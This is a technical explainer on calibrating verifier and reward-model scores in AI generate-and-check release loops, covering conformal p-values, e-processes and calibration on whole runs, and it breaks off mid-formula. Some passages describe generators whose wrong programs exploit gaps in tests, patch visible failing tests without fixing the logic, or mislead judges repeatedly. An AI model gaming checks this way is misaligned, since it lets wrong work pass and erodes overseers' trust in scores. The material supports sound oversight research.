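# Calibrating verifier and reward-model scores without likelihood models or exchangeability

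## Scores, guarantees and the statistics they rest on

In many AI systems, a language model writes an answer, a verifier scores it, and the model uses the score to revise it, repeating until the score is good enough or the budget runs out. A verifier here is any imperfect measure of correctness, such as a few unit tests, a second language model acting as judge, or a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. Calibration uses statistics to relate these scores reliably to correctness, so that the operator can state how often the system will return a wrong answer.

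Classical methods for calibrating scores need either a probability model of the scores or an assumption that new scores behave like a random draw from the old ones. Distribution-free methods drop the probability model, and their guarantees hold for every score distribution that meets a stated structural condition. These methods still make an assumption, because that condition can fail.

### The release loop

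*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives a general description of the loop. At each step, the generator proposes a candidate and the verifier returns a score. Based on the task and all the candidates and scores so far, a release rule either releases the current candidate, meaning that the system outputs it without further checking, or lets the run continue. A run is the whole sequence of candidates and scores on one task. If the run reaches the step limit without a release, the system abstains. The rule has no access to whether a candidate is actually correct.

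The case study uses MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python problems, and splits each problem's test cases into a visible set and a larger hidden set. The verifier's score is the fraction of visible tests that a program passes, and the hidden tests serve as ground truth. A small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, writes ten candidate programs in sequence for each problem.

One of the problems is to write a function that decides whether a list of words follows the same pattern as a list of symbols. For example, red, green, green matches a, b, b. The reference solution first compares the lengths of the two lists and then counts distinct words, distinct symbols and distinct pairs. A candidate that leaves out the length comparison still gives the right result on the example in the prompt, on a pair of empty lists, and on the sample visible test with three words and five symbols, where the counts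 happen to differ anyway. It gets a perfect visible score on those cases, but it wrongly returns True for red, green, red and a, b.

The same structure is also used outside programming. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built a loop for chemistry in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*. The verifier extracts each checkable claim from a model's reasoning, such as a molecular formula, and compares it with databases and physical law. It has the model regenerate only when a check fails.

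### What a raw score means

The meaning of a pass rate of 0.8 depends on both the program and the tests. Most wrong programs reach 0.8 if the tests are easy, but hardly any do if the tests cover awkward cases. For this reason, Cho and Sun refuse to act on raw scores.

Database checks have the same weakness, though it is less obvious. Polat and colleagues found that a naive verifier flagged 116 model-reported band gaps (an electronic property of materials) as errors, although 107 of them (92%) were correct. The check was deterministic and auditable, but it compared the models' experimental values with a database of computed gaps, which run 1 to 2 electronvolts lower.

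A reward model is a model trained on preferences or outcomes to give an output a numerical score. Training on preferences usually leaves the absolute level of the scores undetermined, because it relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Scores of 2 and 1 give a preference probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 102 and 101. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding one constant to every score changes no preference probability. More important for release, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because the training data only compare answers to the same prompt.

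Two reward models can therefore fit the preference data equally well and disagree about which prompts have an answer scoring above a threshold such as 3. This does not affect best-of-n, which generates n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, because adding the same offset to all n scores does not change which is highest. It is a serious problem when a single release threshold applies to every prompt. Training may happen to produce similar offsets across prompts, but the preference loss does not enforce this.

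Language models used as judges output scores that look like probabilities. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) summarises earlier findings that these scores, when taken directly from the model's next-token distribution, are badly overconfident and change with the order of the options.

### Three things called calibration

The word has three meanings in this literature, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

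One meaning of calibration is that a score equals the probability that an output is correct. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, write this condition as Pr[correct | score = p] = p for every p, so 80% of the outputs that score 0.8 are correct. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes how to check this for process reward models. One has the language model complete a partial solution many times, then compares the share of completions that reach the right answer with the reward model's score for that partial solution. The share depends on both the partial solution and the model that completes it, so a score that is calibrated for one generator may not be calibrated for another.

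Under the second meaning, the claim is about a threshold t, namely that the rule "release when the score is at least t" has an error rate of at most some target, usually written α. The scores need not be probabilities. If neither the scores nor t are negative, squaring all of them leaves the rule and its guarantee unchanged.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes split conformal prediction, the standard conformal method for constructing prediction intervals. The method fits any predictive model on half of the data, then computes and sorts the absolute errors on the other half. With 99 held-out cases and a target of 90% coverage, the interval for each new case is the prediction plus or minus the 90th smallest error. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the interval contains the true value with probability at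 least 90%, however poor the model is, although a poor model produces wide intervals.

Interval coverage is an average over all cases, so it may not hold among the cases a release rule selects. If 1,000 programs each have a 90% interval for their hidden-test pass rate, about 100 of those intervals will miss the actual rate. If the system releases the 200 programs whose intervals look best, all 100 misses could be among those 200 without violating the coverage guarantee.

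The first kind of calibration also does not guarantee the second. If 90% of outputs are correct, a verifier that scores every output 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but a rule that accepts at 0.9 releases every output, including all the wrong ones. Kiyani and colleagues use the general form of this example, a verifier that always outputs the base rate, and call the missing property sharpness, meaning how often the score falls near 0 or 1. They show that when a score is calibrated and a reliable but resource-intensive check is available, an optimal policy rejects below one threshold, accepts above another, and runs the check in between. If the verifier's scores cluster near one half, the policy runs the check on most cases.

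If calibration in the first sense holds exactly on the outputs in question, at most 10% of those released with scores of 0.9 or above are wrong. The constant verifier also satisfies this bound, which shows that more than one error rate matters.

### False-release rate and selective error

The false-release rate is the probability that a case is released given that it is bad. Selective error is the share of released outputs that are wrong. The invented figures below compare an easy workload with a hard one. On both, the same verifier leads to the release of 80% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. The last row shows the verifier that always outputs 0.9.

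| 1,000 outputs | Correct / wrong | Correct released | Wrong released | False-release rate | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 900 / 100 | 720 | 5 | 5% | 0.7% |
| Hard tasks, same verifier | 100 / 900 | 80 | 45 | 5% | 36% |
| Easy tasks, constant score of 0.9 | 900 / 100 | 900 | 100 | 100% | 10% |

A user who receives an answer cares about selective error, the share of released answers that are bad. Most testing methods instead control the false-release rate, the share of bad answers that are released, because, unlike selective error, it does not depend on how common bad answers are. A guarantee of "5% error" could refer to either rate, so a reader needs to know which one it means before relying on it.

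There is a further ambiguity in "bad". Kiyani and colleagues count a case as bad when the output is wrong. Cho and Sun count it as bad when the task is infeasible, meaning that the given generator and verifier cannot produce a reliable answer to it. Their choice has a rationale: a wrong first draft on a task that the system will eventually solve is only a search in progress. But it means that their guarantee does not directly cover a wrong program released on a feasible task. They connect the two notions with a bound. Write π for the share of infeasible tasks, α for the false-release rate on them, b for the release rate on feasible tasks, and q for the share of releases on feasible tasks that are wrong. Then

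selective error ≤ q + (1 − q) · πα / (πα + (1 − π)b).

With q = 4%, α = 5% and b = 60%, the bound is about 7% if 30% of tasks are infeasible and 28% if 80% are. The increase comes from the change in workload, since the rule and α are the same in both cases.

Neither error rate penalises abstention. A system that always abstains has a false-release rate of zero, so a report on a release rule should also include how often the rule releases when it should. In the chemistry results of Polat and colleagues, a correction loop cut the error rate on molecular formulas from 22% to 4% among committed answers. But no formula could be extracted from the corrected system's response in 22% of cases, which leaves a pipeline that depends on the formula with nothing to pass on. With these non-answers counted as failures, the corrected system's error rate was 25%.

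### Exchangeability and the conformal p-value

Bounding a false-release rate without a model of the scores requires some other link between past cases and the new one, and the standard link is exchangeability. A list of random quantities is exchangeable if reordering the items does not change their joint distribution. Given the set of values, every order is then equally likely. Exchangeability is weaker than the usual textbook assumption of independent draws from one distribution. Such draws are exchangeable, but so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, which are not independent. Scores that drift upwards over time are not exchangeable, because later scores tend to be higher.

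Suppose that an engineer has collected nine outputs known to be wrong, with verifier scores of 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.57, 0.63, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.91. A new output scores 0.84. The null hypothesis, the claim that the evidence has to overturn, is that the new output is wrong as well and that its score is exchangeable with the nine. The conformal p-value is the rank of the new score among the reference scores:

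p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

One of the nine reference scores, 0.91, is at least as high as the new score, so p = (1 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.2. This is a p-value because, under the null hypothesis, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the ten ranks, so its chance of landing in the top two is 2 in 10. In general, the chance of a p-value of u or less is at most u for any score distribution, and ties only make the p-value larger.

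The 1 in the numerator counts the new score itself. Without it, an output that scored higher than all nine reference failures would receive p = 0, even though a tenth wrong output would do this one time in ten. The correction also means that the p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), which is 0.1 with nine reference failures. A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least 19 reference failures, and a test at the 1% level needs at least 99, each confirmed to be wrong.

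Conformal p-values are valid on average over the random draw of the reference data, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. The error rate can be higher for a particular reference set, and nearly everyone has only one. For example, the rule "release if the output beats all nine failures" has a false-release rate of 10% on average. If the nine scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the chance that all of them fall in the bottom 80% of that distribution is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. Roughly one team in seven would therefore be using a rule whose true false-release rate exceeds 20%, and could not tell from their own p-values.

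### E-processes and Ville's inequality

A p-value's error guarantee covers only one look at the data, but the release loop checks the data after every candidate. With ten independent looks at the 5% level, a wrong output has a 40% chance of passing at least once. Ramdas and Wang (2025) note in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that, in typical settings, an experimenter who keeps collecting data until the p-value drops below the threshold is certain to succeed eventually, even when the null hypothesis is true.

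Their alternative is the e-process, a running measure of evidence that never goes negative, starts at 1, and has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis at any stopping time. A stopping time is any rule for halting that uses only what has happened so far, including "stop as soon as it looks good". An e-process is usually pictured as the money held by a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that are fair or worse. If the hypothesis is true, no stopping rule yields a profit on average, so a large gain is evidence against the hypothesis.

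By Ville's inequality, the chance that an e-process ever reaches 1/α under the null hypothesis is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler leaves as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α. If that happened with probability greater than α, the expected wealth on leaving would be greater than α · (1/α) = 1, which is impossible by the definition of an e-process. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. Since the bound covers all times at once, the operator may check after every candidate and may even decide mid-run to allow more candidates. Statisticians call this property anytime validity. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) applies the same inequality to the related problem of deciding when to cut short a language model's written reasoning.

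A threshold of 1/α is somewhat conservative for release loops, because it has to work for runs of unlimited length and these loops have a step limit. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a lower threshold can suffice over a fixed horizon, provided monitoring stops at that horizon.

### From p-values to evidence

Where no probability model of the scores exists, p-values are the natural starting point for building an e-process. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1. Vovk and Wang (2020), in *E-values*, show that a decreasing, nonnegative function f on the interval from 0 to 1 turns every valid p-value into an e-value exactly when the area under f is at most 1. For a p-value that is uniform between 0 and 1, this area is the expected value of f(p). A valid p-value that is not uniform tends to be larger,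 which can only lower the expectation because f is decreasing.

A convenient choice is f(p) = 0.5/√p, whose area is exactly 1. It converts p = 0.04 to 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A p-value of 0.25 becomes 1, which leaves the evidence unchanged, and larger p-values reduce it, by as much as half at p = 1. The conversion is unfavorable for a single look, because a p-value of 0.04 would pass a conventional 5% test but 2.5 is far below 20. Reaching 20 in one step takes p = 0.000625, and a rank-based p-value can be that small only with at least 1,599 reference failures.

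The evidence from successive steps multiplies. Four p-values of 0.04 in a row give 2.5⁴, about 39, which exceeds the threshold. Arithmetically, even the nine-failure reference set can reach it. Its smallest possible p-value, 0.1, gives a factor of 1.58, so seven consecutive candidates that outscore all nine failures would suffice. This makes the method attractive for a release loop, where no single score may be decisive but a run may keep producing good ones.

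Multiplication is legitimate only if each p-value is valid given everything seen before it, not just valid on its own. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that the next p-value is u or less must be at most u, whatever the earlier candidates and scores were and whatever the reference scores are. Each new factor then has an expected value of at most 1 given the past, so the product cannot grow on average and is an e-process.

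Without the condition, the guarantee can fail. If a generator submits the same wrong program ten times, the verifier gives it the same score each time, so the same p-value appears ten times. Each copy is valid on its own, but the product is (0.5/√p)¹⁰, which reaches 20 whenever p is below about 0.137. A rule meant to keep the false-release rate at 5% therefore has a rate of nearly 14%, and further copies push it towards 25%. A generator that reads its earlier scores before writing the next candidate has many chances to produce subtler versions of this problem.

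Conformal p-values computed from the same reference set are dependent even when the new outputs are independent of one another. Bates and colleagues calculate that two such p-values have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of reference scores. This correlation is small when n is large, but its effect accumulates when many p-values are combined. Fisher's test, which pools p-values by adding their logarithms, has a true error rate of 20.5% at a nominal 5% when the reference set is large and there are three times as many new cases as reference scores.

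Averaging e-values is the safe alternative to multiplying them. Vovk and Wang show that the average of several e-values is an e-value under any dependence, and Ramdas and Wang extend this to a running weighted sum whose weights add up to 1, which is an e-process. However, averaging loses nearly all of the power. If ten p-values of 0.04 are each converted to an e-value of 2.5, their product is about 9,500 but their average is only 2.5. The average will never reach a threshold of 20, however many more candidates of that quality the system produces.

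## How adaptive generation breaks the two standard routes

The two standard ways to calibrate a score are to compare its probability under success with its probability under failure, and to rank it among exchangeable earlier scores. Both work on a fixed batch of independent outputs. In a release loop, however, each new candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones. The analyst then no longer knows the probabilities needed for the comparison, and the scores are no longer exchangeable, so ranking them is not valid.

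### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Cho and Sun write the likelihood version of the evidence after t steps as

Eₜ = [q₁(S₁ | H₀) / q₀(S₁ | H₀)] × … × [q₁(Sₜ | Hₜ₋₁) / q₀(Sₜ | Hₜ₋₁)].

Here Sₜ is the score at step t, and Hₜ₋₁ is the history before it, which consists of the task and all earlier candidates and scores. The probability of Sₜ given Hₜ₋₁ is q₁ if the task is feasible for the system (success) and q₀ if it is infeasible (failure).

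Suppose that a first candidate passes every visible test with probability 0.8 under success and 0.2 under failure. A perfect first score multiplies the evidence by 4. A generator that has just received a perfect score tends to resubmit nearly the same program, so a second perfect score might have probability 0.95 under success and 0.90 under failure, and would multiply the evidence by only 1.06. If the same probabilities hold at the third step, three perfect scores bring the evidence to about 4.5. An analyst who ignored the history and used the factor of 4 each time would get 64, which is above the usual release threshold of 20.

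With the right probabilities, the product is an e-process. Under failure, each score occurs with probability q₀, so the expected factor is the sum of q₀ × (q₁/q₀) over all possible scores, which equals the sum of q₁, or 1. At the second step of the example, the sum is 0.90 × (0.95/0.90) + 0.10 × (0.05/0.10) = 1. If the analyst reuses the first-step ratios, the expected factor at that step is 3.6.

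To apply the formula, the analyst needs both probabilities at every step for every possible history. In Cho and Sun's case study, the verifier runs 30 visible tests, so a score can take 31 values and a ten-step run can produce about 800 trillion score sequences. The history also includes the text of every candidate. A black-box loop yields one sequence per task and no probabilities. The probabilities also depend on the generator, the verifier and the mix of tasks, so changing any of these can make old estimates wrong.

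Errors in estimated ratios compound because the evidence is a product of those ratios. If the expected factor under failure is 1.1 instead of 1 at every step, the expected evidence after 50 steps is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The bound on the chance of reaching 20 then rises from 5% to over 100%, which makes it uninformative. Restoring the 5% guarantee would take a threshold of about 2,350. Over ten steps, the expected evidence is 2.6 and the bound is 13%. The true false-release rate may be much lower than these bounds, because a few runs with enormous evidence can account for most of the average, but the analyst can no longer guarantee this.

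A small mismatch is enough to cause this. For evidence built from p-values, Cho and Sun prove that the false-release rate over T steps is at most α(1 + Mε)ᵀ, where M is the largest factor a single step can contribute and ε is the largest error in any event's probability at a single step. If M is 10, an error of one percentage point gives the factor of 1.1 per step.

Overestimates and underestimates do not cancel either. Suppose the estimated ratio is 1.5 times too high for half of the scores that successful runs produce and 1.5 times too low for the other half. The expected factor under failure is then (1.5 + 0.67)/2, or about 1.08, which compounds to roughly 55 over 50 steps. This is a practical problem for methods that learn the ratios from labelled runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) learned them with classifiers, and its plain 1/α threshold exceeded its strictest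 error targets in long chess games.

### Single scores and whole runs

Ranks avoid the need for probabilities, but they require exchangeability, and whether scores are exchangeable depends on the unit. Suppose an operator draws tasks at random from one population and applies the same generator, verifier and stopping rule to each. Swapping two runs then leaves the joint distribution unchanged, however strongly the steps within each run depend on one another, but swapping two scores within a run, such as the second and the ninth, usually changes it.

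*C-GRPO* (2026), on a training method that uses conformal calibration, likewise notes that conformal validity requires exchangeability across examples, not symmetry within an example. Any number that the operator computes in the same way from each run, such as its highest score, is therefore exchangeable across runs. It is also exchangeable among the bad runs alone, which matters for a false-release rate. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that applying split conformal prediction separately at each step of an agent's work gives no guarantee for the whole trajectory.

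Even exchangeability of whole runs is an assumption about the deployment. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists reasons to doubt it: prompts arrive over time, users adapt to earlier responses, retrieval sources change, and tools create feedback loops. Scores can lose exchangeability with a calibration set in five ways, only some of which leave whole runs exchangeable.

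### Feedback and repeated checks

Feedback changes the distribution of scores within a run. For example, a generator's wrong first drafts might pass 60% of the visible tests on average. If the loop then returns the failing tests and the generator patches those cases without fixing the underlying logic, its wrong fifth attempts might pass 95%. Ranking a wrong fifth attempt against wrong first drafts would then give a very small p-value. Whole runs remain exchangeable if the calibration runs went through the same feedback loop.

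Tasks stop being exchangeable when feedback from one affects another. This happens if the system stores lessons from earlier tasks in a memory, or if a user rewords and resubmits a request that failed. A related problem arises in laboratory design, where a model fitted to existing data proposes the next inputs to test. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) uses the term feedback covariate shift for this setting, in which the new inputs depend on the old data but the relationship between inputs and labels stays fixed. A team that rewrites its prompts after studying its calibration failures creates a similar dependence.

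Repeated checking causes errors even where each score, taken alone, is exchangeable with the reference scores. Cho and Sun's argument needs no independence between steps. Let cₜ be a floor on the chance that a bad run passes the check at step t, whatever happened before. The chance that the run gets through T steps without a release is at most (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − c_T). Since 1 − c is never more than e^(−c), this is at most e^(−(c₁ + … + c_T)). Therefore

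false-release rate ≥ 1 − e^(−(c₁ + … + c_T)).

If a wrong candidate has at least a 5% chance of passing at each step, whatever happened at earlier steps, the false-release rate is at least 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, over ten steps and at least 92% over fifty. This bound applies to generators that keep producing new candidates, each with a fresh chance of passing. If a generator keeps resubmitting one wrong program, every check gives the same result, and the false-release rate stays at 5%.

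Whole runs also stay exchangeable under repeated checking, as long as calibration and deployed runs follow the same stopping rule. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves this for a system that decides how many samples to draw as it goes, with a stopping rule that may use the task and the samples but not the true answer. Calibrating with a fixed number of samples and deploying with an adaptive number breaks exchangeability. So does a benchmark script that ends each calibration run as soon as a program passes the hidden tests, because those tests aren't available in deployment.

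### Keeping the highest score

Best-of-n has a similar effect without any feedback. If eight wrong candidates have independent scores, the chance that at least one scores in the top 5% of wrong candidates is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Ranking the top-scoring candidate against individual wrong candidates therefore makes it look far more unusual than it is.

Selecting the highest-scoring candidate also changes which errors matter. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that as the number of independent candidates grows, the chance that the winner is correct approaches the share of correct candidates at the very top of the score range. Suppose half of all candidates are correct, but 1% are wrong programs that exploit a gap in the tests and outscore everything else. A single candidate is one of these exploits 1% of the time, but the best of 100 is one 63% of the time.

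In Iyengar's tests of real verifiers, selecting the answer with the highest combined score from many weak verifiers gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method gave about 43%, worse than the 46–49% from a single judge call. A verifier's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the highest-scoring answers.

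Whole runs again remain exchangeable if every calibration task uses the same n and the same selection rule. The operator then has to rank the selected candidate's score among the scores of the candidates selected in the calibration runs.

### Tasks that mislead the verifier every time

Some errors persist no matter how often the system retries. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Asking more judges about such an answer mostly repeats the mistake.

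Scores also cluster by task. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, a task's average verifier score correlated at 0.59 with how often the agent solved it. Across all tasks, a randomly chosen correct candidate outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time, but this fell to 75% when both came from the same task. Part of the verifier's apparent ability to identify correct candidates therefore came from separating easy tasks from hard ones, which doesn't help decide whether to release a particular candidate.

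This clustering explains a result in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), which drew programs repeatedly until one passed a benchmark's basic unit tests. The false-positive rate rose with the number of attempts, even though each draw was independent of the last. The easy tasks were solved within a few attempts, leaving the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When a false positive was penalized four times as heavily as a correct answer was rewarded, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even with no penalty for computation.

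Clustering reduces the effective size of a reference set. Suppose an engineer collects ten nearly identical scores from each of 100 failed tasks. A new score that beats all 1,000 gets a p-value of 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. But the scores come from only 100 separate tasks, and the chance that a new failed task outscores all of them is 1/101, or about 1%, so the p-value is about ten times too small.

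Dependence between scores can by itself make a sequential test raise false alarms in nearly every run. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a monitor for time-series forecasts that ranks each new forecast error among past ones and multiplies the resulting evidence. If the scores are exchangeable, it should raise a false alarm in at most about 3 of 60 runs. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, and consecutive forecasts shared 95 of them, so their scores were nearly identical. In simulations with no change to detect, this overlap raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 to 58 or 59. Most release loops probably have less overlap, so the effect may not be as large there.

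Using only every 96th score restored validity in the version of the simulation where the scorer already had the true parameters. The equivalent in a release loop is to use one number per task. Whole runs remain exchangeable even when errors persist, because each cluster of similar scores belongs to a single task and moves with it when the tasks are reordered.

### Updates to the model or the scorer

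Updates differ from the other four breaks because they make the runs themselves incomparable. The main example in *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) is a hospital that retrains its question-answering model every week on its own cases. The confidence score changes with the model, so a threshold calibrated in March was set for a model that the hospital no longer uses in April. Runs from before and after an update are not exchangeable, even when each run is summarised by a single number.

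A better generator can make an old threshold less safe. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests of the programming benchmark HumanEval rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current rates will differ.

Stroebl and colleagues appear to report the opposite, that weaker models produce more false positives. The two findings are compatible because they use different denominators. Iyengar's figure is the share of wrong programs that pass, or the false-release rate. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, or the selective error. Suppose a strong model with 90% accuracy and a weak one with 10% each write 1,000 programs, and every correct program passes. If 31 of the strong model's 100 wrong programs also pass, its false-release rate is 31%, but only about 3%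 of its 931 passing programs are wrong. If about 14 of the weak model's 900 wrong programs pass, its false-release rate is about 2%, but about 12% of its 114 passing programs are wrong.

Recalibrating the threshold can remove this effect for verifiers with numerical scores, but a pass/fail test suite has no threshold to recalibrate. Iyengar compared two Llama models of different sizes under 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19. After Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9, about as many as expected by chance.

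Even an update that improves the scorer can invalidate the ranks. In another simulation by Han and colleagues, the scorer estimated the noise level of the data as it ran. As the estimate became more accurate, the scores rose, so each new score looked extreme next to older ones. With the default warm-up period, every variant that learned the noise level raised a false alarm in all 60 runs, while variants with a fixed estimate did so in 1 to 3 runs. Longer warm-up periods eliminated the alarms. Calibrating a scorer while it is still learning risks the same error.

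The direct remedy is to recalibrate after each update, and *C-GRPO* claims validity for each recalibrated checkpoint separately. If a program can check the answers, recalibrating mostly requires computation, because the team can run the new model on the old calibration tasks as long as the update did not train on them. When people judge the outputs instead, they need to label the new model's outputs.

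### Two deployments with the same scores

Suppose two companies send the same requests to the same coding system and receive the same programs, with identical visible tests and scores. One program is the flawed pattern matcher described earlier, which never compares the lengths of its two lists. It is correct for the first company's purpose, because the two lists there always have equal lengths, but wrong for the second, where the lengths sometimes differ.

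Now suppose every program is like this one, correct at the first company and wrong at the second. A release rule that uses only the requests, programs and scores must release the same share at both. If it releases 70%, the first company gets most of its correct programs, but the second has a false-release rate of 70%. A rule that limits false releases at the second company to 5% can release at most 5% of the correct programs at the first.

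Cho and Sun prove a graded version of this limit. The release rate on feasible tasks can exceed the rate on infeasible ones by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of their records, where a record consists of the run and the reference scores. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. For example, a rule can release on 60% of feasible tasks and 5% of infeasible ones only if the distance is at least 0.55. If the verifier gives similar scores to both kinds of task, changing the release rule cannot overcome this limit.

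If both companies calibrated on the same labelled programs last month, their records are still identical, so the old labels alone do not distinguish their situations. Those labels become informative only with an assumption that links them to the present. The companies could assume that today's runs are exchangeable with last month's or, more weakly, that today's failures do not tend to score higher than the failures in the reference set. Without such an assumption, they need fresh labels from their own deployments.

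Monitoring the scores cannot replace those labels. Xie recommends alarms that detect when a deployed system's behaviour has changed, but an alarm based only on verifier scores would behave identically at both companies. To distinguish them, it would also need outcomes, such as the human corrections that Xie also suggests monitoring. Khosravi and Huo obtain a fresh label in every round from a deterministic check, such as a rule about drug dosages. Their guarantee covers only failures that the check detects, so the operator needs other safeguards against any harm it misses.

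## Calibrating on whole runs

Whole runs can stay exchangeable even when individual scores do not. An operator with a frozen pipeline and a steady supply of similar tasks can therefore calibrate on runs, using one number from each. This is the first remedy to try because it needs no model of what happens inside a run.

### The rule

Take m calibration runs that failed, meaning that no candidate up to the step limit was correct. For each run, record the highest verifier score that any candidate received. Sort these m maxima and let c be the k-th smallest, where

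k = (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

In deployment, the rule releases a candidate only if its score is strictly above c. If k is m + 1, there is no such maximum, so c is infinite and the rule never releases a candidate. The bad case here is a run with no correct candidate, which stands in for an infeasible task. The rule keeps the false-release rate at or below α.

This follows from the rank argument behind conformal p-values, applied to run maxima. If a new failed run is exchangeable with the m failed calibration runs, its maximum exceeds c only if it ranks among the top m + 1 − k of all m + 1 maxima. This has probability at most (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1), which the choice of k keeps at or below α. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses the same argument in control theory, for full-horizon trajectories produced by one fixed policy.

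The argument uses only each run's maximum score, so the steps within a run can depend on one another in any way. The timing of a release doesn't matter either, because a release at any step requires a score above c, which means the run's maximum is also above c. The operator can release at the first score above c, wait for a second one, or leave the timing to a person's judgement. The scorer can also learn during a run, as long as it starts every run in the same state, because the maximum is then still the same function of each run.

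*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to image generators that sometimes reproduce a training image. Its monitor scores each of 18 denoising steps and raises an alarm if any score crosses the threshold. The paper sets that threshold using the highest score from each run that ended in a new image. It compares this method with a Bonferroni correction, the usual remedy for repeated tests, which calibrates every step separately at level α/18. At α = 5%, the correction needs at least 359 calibration runs, while calibrating on the maximum needs 19.

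The correction is also much stricter than necessary, because neighbouring steps have similar scores and tend to raise false alarms on the same runs. Its false-alarm rates were about 2% with both scores that Jing and colleagues tried, compared with 4.4% and 5.0% for the maximum. Both methods caught over 99% of the copied images, and calibrating the maximum caught them clearly earlier with one of the two scores. The experiment excluded images that only partly resembled a training image, so these detection rates are for easy cases.

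When scores tend to rise during a run, a single threshold for all steps is hard for early candidates to pass, because the higher scores of late candidates determine it. The engineer can reduce this problem by subtracting from each score the typical score for that step, estimated on separate runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), on failure monitors for robots, pads shorter runs to a common length and then calibrates the largest deviation from such a step-by-step average. The engineer can use any scoring function, provided it is fixed before calibration.

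### A worked case with 30 failed runs

With m = 30 and α = 10%, (m + 1)(1 − α) is 27.9, so k = 28 and c is the third-highest maximum. The bound on the false-release rate is 3/31, or 9.7%.

Suppose that the score is the share of 30 visible tests that a program passes, and that the three highest maxima among the failed runs are 30/30, 30/30 and 29/30. Then c is 29/30, and the rule releases any program with a perfect score. The rule can therefore still release programs when two failed runs reach a perfect score. If a third did, c would be 1, and the rule would always abstain because no score exceeds 1.

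The rule abstains because three of the 30 failures have perfect scores, which gives a new perfect score a conformal p-value of (1 + 3)/31, or 12.9%, above the 10% target. An unlucky sample can also cause abstention. If 5% of all failed runs reach a perfect score, a rule that releases perfect scores is well within the target, but a sample of 30 failures still contains three or more perfect scores about 19% of the time.

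Coarse scores make this outcome common. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of failures in language-model agents, sorts partial runs into a limited number of risk states. At a false-alarm budget of 10%, 25 of its 48 fitted monitors raised no alerts on any test run, including all 12 on the WebArena benchmark. So many successful calibration runs had reached the highest-risk state that every admissible threshold excluded it.

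The same experiments show why "strictly above" matters in code. An earlier comparison used 32-bit numbers, and rounding caused scores tied with the threshold to count as above it. This inflated both the false alarms and the share of failures caught for several monitors.

If the rule always abstains, the engineer needs a verifier that can distinguish among the runs that now get perfect scores, for instance by running more tests. Lowering the threshold by hand voids the guarantee. Trying several new scores on the same 30 runs and keeping the one that releases the most also voids it, because the scoring function was not fixed before calibration.

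### Wrong outputs on tasks that the system could solve

The guarantee covers only runs with no correct candidate, so it doesn't limit, for example, the chance of releasing a wrong third draft when the fifth would have been right.

In a variant of the rule that covers this case, the engineer records the highest score of a wrong candidate in every calibration run, successful or not, or minus infinity if the run has none. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these values. A wrong release requires a wrong candidate that scores above the threshold, so at most a share α of all runs can end in a wrong release. The variant takes more labelling, because the engineer has to find the wrong candidates within each run.

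The error rate is also measured over all runs, including those where the system releases nothing. If α is 5% and the system releases an output on half of the tasks, up to 10% of the released outputs may be wrong.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, control this kind of error rate for agents that retrieve documents and call tools before they give a final answer. They combine the risk scores of all steps into one number per run and accept the run if that number is low enough. Their threshold is the most permissive one for which

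(1 + accepted failed runs) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

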